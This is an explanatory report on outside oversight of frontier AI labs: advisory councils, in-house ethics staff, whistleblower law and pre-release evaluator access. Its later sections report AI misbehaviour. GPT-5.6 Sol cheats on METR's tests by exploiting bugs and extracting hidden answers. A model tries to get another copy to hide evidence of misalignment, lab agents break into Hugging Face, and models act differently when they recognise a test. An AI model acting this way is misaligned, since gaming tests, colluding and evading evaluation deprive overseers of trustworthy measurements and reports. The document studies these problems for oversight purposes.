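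Even the board's best-known success was temporary. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, partnered with Axon to start a trial of body cameras with face recognition (Edmonton Police Service, *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). Smith called it early field research and not a product launch, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald. Friedman objected that there had been too little public debate, testing and expert vetting. By then he was speaking to a reporter and had no right to see Axon's plans or be consulted about them.

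An adviser can therefore resign to embarrass a company, warn the public and perhaps win a delay, but she can do this only once. Before she leaves, executives have to consider how her departure would hurt them. Afterward she no longer has that leverage or hears about unannounced products, and the company can replace her with someone less likely to object. The members who resigned from Axon's ethics board had stayed on when the company rejected their advice before, and saved their resignations for a dispute that anyone could understand. A disagreement about the wording of a safety test would probably not have made the news.

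The right to publish advice doesn't have this drawback, since a board can use it repeatedly. In most disputes it is probably more useful than the threat to resign, provided the company can't edit the advice first.

### OpenAI's council and the adult mode

OpenAI consulted several outside specialists informally for months before announcing a formal council in October 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight members, mostly researchers in psychology, mental health and the use of technology. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), their job is to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interaction with AI. The company had already said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it "remains accountable for the choices we make".

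OpenAI says the advisers helped it decide which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and that their comments changed the tone of those messages. This could matter a good deal to a frightened parent. But OpenAI was asking how to carry out a plan it already had, which is the easiest kind of advice for a company to take.

Hours after OpenAI introduced its council of wellbeing advisers, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults, which surprised his staff. OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it. The Wall Street Journal reported this in March, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarizes the Journal's account. The advisers argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent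 and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One of them, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned against creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

Errors in OpenAI's age-estimation system supported the worry about minors. The system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, The Decoder reports. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so that error rate could have led it to treat around 12 million of them as adults.

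OpenAI postponed the feature in early March and shelved it indefinitely later that month. It told the Financial Times that it first wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, a reason close to the council's concerns. That similarity is the best evidence that the advisers mattered, but there are several other explanations. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers could not reliably keep illegal scenarios out of the model's sexual content, employees doubted that the product fitted the company's mission, and investors saw a risk to the company's reputation for little gain. The article suggests that the investors may have been decisive. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) mentions the objections from staff and investors but not the council.

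The council probably added to the pressure, but OpenAI kept to its plan for weeks after a unanimous objection from advisers it had picked, and changed the plan only after people with more leverage had also complained. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

The public learned of the objection from a newspaper, not from the council. Members do appear in public. In October 2026, for example, Mathilde Cerioli joined a panel in Washington on teenagers and AI, which Langreo (2026) covered for Education Week in *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures*. But OpenAI hosted the event and its chief of global affairs moderated it, so her appearance is weak evidence that members could publish a dissent. OpenAI's page about the council now lists six people instead of eight. The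 company doesn't explain the change there, and people leave councils for many ordinary reasons.

### Clinicians and ChatGPT's behavior

OpenAI has documented much more about its work with clinicians. In 2025, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped it change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), some wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, while others rated different models' answers or commented on the general approach. OpenAI used detailed guides to good and bad responses to train the model, and had outside experts review its definitions and policies.

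OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Models should now respect users' relationships with other people, avoid confirming beliefs that may be delusions, and watch for indirect signs of suicide risk. OpenAI says the revision made longstanding goals more explicit, and it doesn't identify which changes came from the clinicians.

OpenAI then tested the updated GPT-5 on deliberately difficult conversations. Clinicians compared its answers with those of an older model, GPT-4o, and an automated grader compared the updated model with the previous version of GPT-5.

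| Type of conversation | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Answers that met OpenAI's standard, as graded automatically: previous GPT-5, then updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

The improvement looks real, but its size depends on who did the grading. On emotional reliance, the automated failure rate fell from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%, while clinicians saw a drop of 42%. The two comparisons use different older models, so they needn't match. OpenAI also wrote the standard, picked the test conversations and published the results. MIT researchers provide some outside support. They found that the newer model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT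 users lost touch with reality*, an article carried by the MIT Media Lab.

Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. A lab that consults experts therefore has to choose between conflicting judgments in a large minority of cases, and the published figures don't show whose judgment the lab followed.

Perhaps the most lasting result is that OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for its future models. A later team would have to deliberately drop the tests to stop looking for these problems.

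Labs can also leave good advice unused for months. An earlier study by the MIT lab and OpenAI led to the idea of prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. The safety researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and three employees told the article's reporters that some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed. OpenAI introduced break reminders only after reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. A reminder to take a break is a simple precaution that didn't need especially strong evidence, even if the doubts about the study were fair.

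### Asking the public

Clinicians can judge whether an answer is likely to endanger a patient, but they have no special authority on what a chatbot should say about religion or politics. Companies have sometimes proposed asking the public about these questions. In May 2023, for example, OpenAI invited proposals for a democratic process to decide what rules AI systems should follow.

*Going public* (Groves, 2023) examines what this kind of participation amounted to inside commercial labs. The study, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on interviews with nine people who worked on public participation in the labs and three outside experts. It uses the ladder of citizen participation, a scale that Sherry Arnstein devised for urban planning. The scale runs from officials merely informing people, or only appearing to listen to them, up to citizens making the decision.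 By that measure, OpenAI's council and its clinicians were both well short of the top.

The practitioners thought participation could make their technology more beneficial, but used it only occasionally and had no shared terms or standards for it. They said participation took a lot of time and money, and that their managers had other incentives. Some felt cut off from the teams that built the products. Commercial secrecy also limited what they could do, and members of the public are unlikely to give useful advice on a product that practitioners cannot describe to them.

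Twelve interviews can't establish how common these problems are, and Groves calls the study exploratory and makes no specific policy recommendations. Labs may also have changed their practices since 2023, when the study was done. But most of the people she interviewed ran the participation projects and had little reason to play down their own importance, so their admission that labs rarely used these methods is fairly convincing.

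Groves also found that participation is harder when a model has no specific intended use. In one of her examples from outside the labs, residents of a Bristol neighborhood worked with architects on affordable homes in their area, so it was clear whom to involve. In another, a team of trans and non-binary people designed a prototype voice assistant to reflect their own goals. A general-purpose chatbot has users in many countries who want different things from it, and it also affects people who never use it. A lab that wants the public's advice must first decide whom to ask, which gives it much the same control as choosing a council's members.

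## Ethics and safety researchers employed by the labs

A researcher employed by a frontier lab can read the plan for a product while its designers are still debating it, look through logs and checkpoints, and ask an engineer directly why a test failed, without waiting for the company to send her documents. Much of her influence may never appear in a report, because she can persuade a colleague to add a test or drop a feature before the company announces anything.

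Some safety problems are hard to study without working at a lab. Safety researchers often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs that it is planning something harmful. At OpenAI, Tomek Korbak worked on finding out why this monitoring had become less reliable in the company's Astra models, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter he published with Wang and Balesni after the company fired all three in 2026. An outsider could hardly have done this work without seeing how OpenAI trained the models.

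In return for this access, the researcher usually needs the company's approval to publish. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, cited tighter limits on publishing when he left OpenAI in October 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, had told Fortune (2024) two months earlier that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over research on the risks of advanced AI. The economist Tom Cunningham later left and told colleagues that his team was becoming an advocacy arm for the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, rejected that description in an internal memo, Windows Central reports.

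She also gives up some distance from the company. For example, she may own shares that would lose value if a release went badly. If her work makes her unpopular, she perhaps gives up some job security too. Outsiders often can't tell why a critic lost her job. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in early 2026 after she opposed the planned adult mode for ChatGPT. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*.

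### Studies of ethics staff

The best-known interview studies are now mainly useful as history. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) describes Silicon Valley "ethics owners", employees whose job was to coordinate work on ethics across a company. Their colleagues tended to believe that clever engineers could handle ethical questions themselves, that better technology would fix most problems, and that the market set the limits of what a company could do.

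*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics. They struggled to get attention for ethics when their colleagues were trying to launch a product. Companies rewarded what they could measure, and a harm that hasn't happened is hard to measure. Most ethics staff could only persuade, so they depended on relationships, which frequent reorganizations broke up. Raising a problem therefore became a personal risk, especially for people from marginalized groups.

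A later interview study, *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), covered eight technology companies, some of which were just creating full-time ethics jobs. Because the teams were small and new, contractors and volunteers strongly influenced the work. A volunteer can stop an embarrassing mistake but has another job and probably can't spend a month checking a model. The researchers found participants partly by searching LinkedIn for job titles such as "responsible AI", so they may have missed people who had already left or lost those jobs.

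More recent research suggests the obstacles have lasted. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng and Balayn, 2026) reviewed 161 studies spanning six years and found that practitioners still lacked training, consistent support from their organizations and methods suited to their daily work. Deng and Balayn both work at Microsoft Research, so a large AI company does sometimes let its staff publish unflattering findings about the industry, though a review of published studies is much less sensitive than an account of failed tests at one's own employer.

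*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes the emotional strain on staff who keep raising concerns about fairness in workplaces that reward speed. Over time they may withdraw or come to accept the company's priorities, which is a form of capture. The study recommends making ethical checks a required part of development so they don't depend on one determined person.

Few of these findings come from frontier labs specifically, and employees with complaints may be more willing to give interviews. Still, studies seven years apart describe ethics staff facing much the same difficulty: they are responsible for a problem but have little authority over the people who could fix it.

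### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

In 2020, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. They wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with several colleagues and the linguist Emily Bender. The paper covers the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from text on the internet. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She replied that she would do so only if Google met certain conditions, including explaining who had criticized the paper and how. Otherwise, she said, she would arrange a date to leave. Google told her in December that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately.

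Gebru says that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned. He said the authors had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at short notice. Google also objected to an email Gebru had sent other employees criticizing its diversity efforts.

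Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its security rules by copying confidential documents and other employees' private information out of the company. She had reportedly used a script to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

The dispute over whether Gebru resigned is partly about wording, since she had mentioned leaving and Google chose the day. Google's control over the paper matters more here. Gebru needed Google's consent to publish under its name, so she couldn't ignore its view that her literature review was one-sided, as a university researcher could have. The paper came out the following month anyway and became one of the most widely cited criticisms of language models. Google failed to suppress the criticism and lost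 the two people best placed to act on it inside the company.

### Dissolved and reorganized teams

Companies have also broken up whole teams. The table lists some of the main cases.

| Company and team | Year | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | 2023 | Laid off the remaining members but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI |
| Meta, Responsible AI | 2023 | Moved most of the staff to teams working on generative AI |
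| OpenAI, Superalignment | 2024 | Divided the work among other research teams after both leaders resigned |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | 2024 | Moved the staff to other teams when Brundage, its leader, left |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | 2025 | Spread the work across several teams after another change of leader |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | 2026 | Reassigned the staff and made the team's leader chief futurist |

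A company that breaks up a team doesn't necessarily abandon its work. An ethicist who moves into a product group may hear about a new feature sooner than she would in a separate department. But the effect is hard to judge from outside, as with OpenAI's Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks. OpenAI said that groups working on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards now shared the work, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. That arrangement might be sensible, but it makes it harder for outsiders to know whom to contact, or who would object if a test were skipped.

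The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team is more worrying. OpenAI created the team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned within a year and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Fortune reports that by August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. OpenAI could have hired replacements, so that figure doesn't establish how many safety researchers it had afterward, but the outside contacts of those who left would have had to build new relationships.

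Departures continued in 2026, when at least four senior figures left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February with public explanations or complaints, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Zoe Hitzig, who worked on ethics and policy at OpenAI, resigned over plans for advertising in ChatGPT, where people discuss their health and relationships. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote when he left that he had often found it hard to act on one's values. But City AM's *Should we be worried that AI's referees are leaving the pitch?* notes that such departures have not always been only about ethics. Rival labs also offer these researchers jobs, so a count of departures would overstate the number of protests.

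### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

The most important recent case for outside researchers is that of Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni helped investigate how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR to examine the incident independently, with Korbak as the technical contact. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, saw internal records, and METR released a detailed report in late August. Balesni was also trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor. Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

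On September 1, The Information published an article about a technique behind the Astra model that had raised security concerns. OpenAI began investigating the article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

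News of the dismissals broke on October 1. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later the researchers published their letter, addressed to the groups that oversee safety at the company. They denied being the source for The Information and said the article had hurt their own efforts to keep models monitorable.

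They gave different accounts of why they were fired. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, with the implication that he had leaked company secrets. He denied sharing any. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues added that Balesni had kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from what he shared.

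Wang's case involved an executive's email account, which she had been given access to for recruiting. She later asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. She said the executive's messages appeared in her inbox with nothing to distinguish them from her own, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI replied on October 9 that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that the three researchers had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations to keep the promise to let auditors work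 inside the company, keep models monitorable and let safety researchers talk openly with outside colleagues. METR declined to comment.

On October 22, the Journal reported that some of the three had used disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal for work but that using the app was not the only reason for the firings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

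The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has an interest in stopping leaks, and disappearing messages make it hard to check what an employee shared. The three did not discuss Signal in their letter. But OpenAI has never said publicly what information they mishandled or what harm resulted. Korbak and colleagues also point out that the company was still writing its policies during the unprecedented Hugging Face investigation. The three may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly because of whom they were talking to.

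In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on the safety team, for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

These disputes also affect investigators outside OpenAI. An investigator can request a log only if she knows it exists. Suppose she asks whether the company had switched on its monitoring during a particular training run. An engineer might once have answered in two minutes. After seeing colleagues lose their jobs, he may send the question to a lawyer or decide it is safer not to reply. She would still have formal access but learn less from it.

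Nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff now behave this way, and the claim that they are afraid comes mainly from the three people the company fired. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end or limit outside access, but EconoTimes reports that later in October the company said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors. The three also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. That seems right whichever side one believes, because a written rule about approved topics and channels would protect employees who follow it and make it easier for the company to justify firing those who don't.

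### Whether scarce talent gives staff leverage

Although labs can dismiss researchers abruptly, Brookings' *Researchers United?*, written by a venture capitalist in early 2025, argues that those researchers are powerful. One technologist had told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and some star researchers were earning $5 million or more a year. A lab can't easily replace such people, so it has to take their views seriously. The author concedes that probably no single employee could stop a release, and that leaders control the budgets.

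The argument fits the people who train models much better than it fits ethicists, since a lab could lose its whole ethics team and still release its next model on time. The strongest example of staff power had little to do with ethics. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the employees threatened to leave unless he was reinstated, and he was back within days. Fortune reports that three directors focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats.

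In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter on the right to warn about AI, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that bar employees from criticizing them over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Until that existed, they wanted to be free to go to the public.

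OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024). That answered only part of the request, because neither is independent of the company. OpenAI had made a related concession a few weeks earlier, when it stopped holding former employees to agreements not to criticize it. Those agreements threatened people's shares, and press coverage of them had embarrassed the company while it was trying to recruit.

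Jacob Coxon's case is more encouraging for the theory, though hard to interpret. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic doing pre-training research, the field in which labs compete hardest for staff. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Several Anthropic employees supported him publicly, including Evan Hubinger, a safety lead, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

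Later that week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access like employees have and the right to publish without the company's editorial control. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two events together but doesn't claim that one caused the other. Altman made a similar promise the same day as Amodei.

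Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing, but the labs were under a lot of other pressure. Their agents had broken into outside systems, and American politicians were discussing urgent regulation. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which asked for slower development so that safety work could catch up. Amodei used the petition's title for his plan. That is fairly good evidence that organized employees can influence what executives say, and somewhat weaker evidence that they can change what a lab does. The signers kept their jobs and access, which Coxon gave up.

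### Whistleblower protection

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence," the 2024 letter, argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that concerned its signatories were legal. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, partly closes that gap. It forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no other law has been broken. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

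The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pre-training researcher such as Coxon might not qualify. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with the power to investigate. The act doesn't give them a right to go to a newspaper or an outside evaluator, so it probably would not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR. It also sets a threshold for catastrophic risk much like the one in Anthropic's draft bill, so an ethicist who reported discrimination by a model would have to rely on other laws.

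In the European Union, general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and employees can report such breaches confidentially to the EU's AI Office. This helps a researcher who can identify a breach more than one who thinks her company is following the rules but still making a terrible mistake.

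## Invited testing before a model's release

Labs sometimes invite a few outside organizations to test a new model before its release, usually for one to three weeks, and summarize the results in the system card. Besides METR, these organizations include Apollo Research, which looks for deception, and SecureBio, which tests for biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The British and American governments also have testing institutes. The evaluators mostly choose their own tests, within limits the lab sets.

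### From contract to system card

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work the company asks of outsiders. In one, independent evaluation, a team applies its own methods to a broad question, such as whether a model can plan laboratory work. In another, expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their field. For GPT-5, a panel tried biological scenarios on a version that refused nothing and scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice.

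In a methodology review, outsiders check an experiment the lab has run. OpenAI used one before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Someone could retrain the model to do harm, so OpenAI did this first to see how harmful it could become. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment. OpenAI instead spent several weeks showing reviewers its methods and results, changed the procedure in response to their comments, and published its reasons for rejecting the suggestions it didn't adopt.

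OpenAI's outside evaluators sign a confidentiality agreement. The company offers to pay them and reviews their reports before publication. By default, evaluators get the model in roughly the form customers will use, but OpenAI allows deeper access when it thinks the question requires it.

The agreed scope can be narrow. In September 2026, METR (2026) looked at whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR used five tasks and had 10 business days of access through an API, which lets an evaluator's software send messages to the model. It did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.

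Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions METR's testing to customers. The executive summary of the model's *System Card* (2026) reports only that external testing "produced findings consistent with" Anthropic's conclusion about AI research. This summary is fair, but a hurried reader might think METR had approved the whole model.

Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had used almost the same phrase about METR in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, where it was more misleading. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on background research and on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own. Most of the "external testing" was therefore a review of evidence that did not come from METR's own tests.

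### Levels of access

An evaluator with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Gray-box access also lets her see some of the model's internals or fine-tune it, which means training it further on her own examples. White-box access lets her see all of the internals, including the activations, which are the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a prompt.

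If a model gives a particular dangerous answer 1% of the time, an evaluator with black-box access who asks 100 times has about a 37% chance of never seeing it. With gray-box access, she might get log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text. If the answer is short and she knows its wording, she can use them to calculate its probability directly.

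She also needs information about the model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat documents and testing time as separate from access to the model. A lab gives its model standing instructions in a system prompt, and an evaluator who has read them can better tell whether the model refused a task because it couldn't do it or because of an instruction. A list of topics excluded from the training data suggests what the model may not know, and transcripts of the lab's own tests might show that a reassuring score came from poor testing. But documents can't replace access to the model's internals. Even with the full training data, an evaluator limited to black-box access would struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

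Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The limits in the last column of the table follow from what each level leaves out.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What she can support | What she can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including checkpoints, written reasoning and versions without safety training; basic documents; details of safeguards; at least 20 business days | That the model has certain dangerous abilities, or that certain attacks get past its safeguards | That no serious danger remains |
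| AL2 | Adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning, the responses of safety filters, and an account of the lab's testing methods | A firmer estimate of what the model can do when someone tries hard to bring it out | That the model isn't concealing an ability or a goal |
| AL3 | Adds activations, full test reports and a breakdown of the training data; more than 20 business days | Whether the internals show signs of deception, and whether the lab's reported results hold up | How often the model harms people in ordinary use |

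AL1 is more demanding than it sounds. When METR tested Opus 5.5, for example, it had half the time AL1 requires. Charnock and colleagues think labs could already provide AL2, since companies have offered most parts of it before. But as of January 2026, the group knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model.

Researchers also use the labels differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the three levels but puts the raw chain of thought at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include it in AL1. A lab and an evaluator could therefore agree on AL1 access but have different expectations about whether it includes the raw chain of thought.

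For an ethics researcher, the omission of records of ordinary use matters more. Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for testing dangerous abilities, which may not require these records. But a psychologist studying emotional dependence could have everything in AL3 and still not know how many users are affected.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with better access than many outside evaluators get. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, instructions for setting up its coding software, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report.

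METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model can complete half the time. To find it, METR runs the model on software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the model's estimated chance of success is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 11 hours may work for much less than 11 hours on a task of that length, since the horizon measures the time a person would need.

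GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
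|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

For example, suppose a model attempts 30-hour tasks ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. On these tasks alone, counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30% and a time horizon below 30 hours. Counting it as success gives 70% and a horizon above 30 hours, and discarding those runs gives 50% and a horizon of exactly 30 hours.

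Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. The figure of over 270 hours is also well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

It nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion is reasonable, but those scores came from OpenAI, the company under evaluation.

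The extra access probably helped METR more in assessing the model's behavior. METR observed the model reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI shared reports of internal incidents, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behavior, because OpenAI's monitoring might also catch something worse. This is only modest reassurance, since the monitoring could still miss more skillful concealment. METR warned that if future models visibly misbehave less, they may have learned to evade detection. It said a traditional pre-release evaluation can't determine whether they have, because that requires deep access to the lab's internal systems.

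Better access also doesn't help much when the tests are too easy. In the same month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident judgment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were getting harder to measure.

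METR (2026) published its pre-release findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The findings dated from September 23, nearly seven weeks earlier, and concerned an early snapshot of the model. METR referred readers to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on much more internal information.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave better because it suspects that someone is testing it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Evaluators with ordinary black-box access couldn't run this check because they can't edit the model's reasoning.

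Reading the chain of thought isn't enough either. When Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo Research therefore wants labs to give outside evaluators access to activations. It argues that outsiders should get the equivalent of any access a lab's own staff used, unless the lab can show that they don't need it. Apollo tests models for the labs and would benefit from this rule, but its argument is sound. The lab has already built the tools, presumably because it thought simpler tests might mislead its staff.

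Anthropic more recently reported that in 43% of transcripts from its automated behavior tests, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. Outside evaluators can't supply that estimate without access comparable to Anthropic's.

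### How long evaluators have had

The table gives published testing times for selected models. The figures for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 come from METR's own reports. The others come from miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. Those figures are less certain because Claude did the research for the post and miclchen spot-checked the results. Charnock and colleagues also report the short access to Sonnet 4.5, citing Anthropic's system card.

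| Model | Released or evaluated | Evaluator | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
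| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
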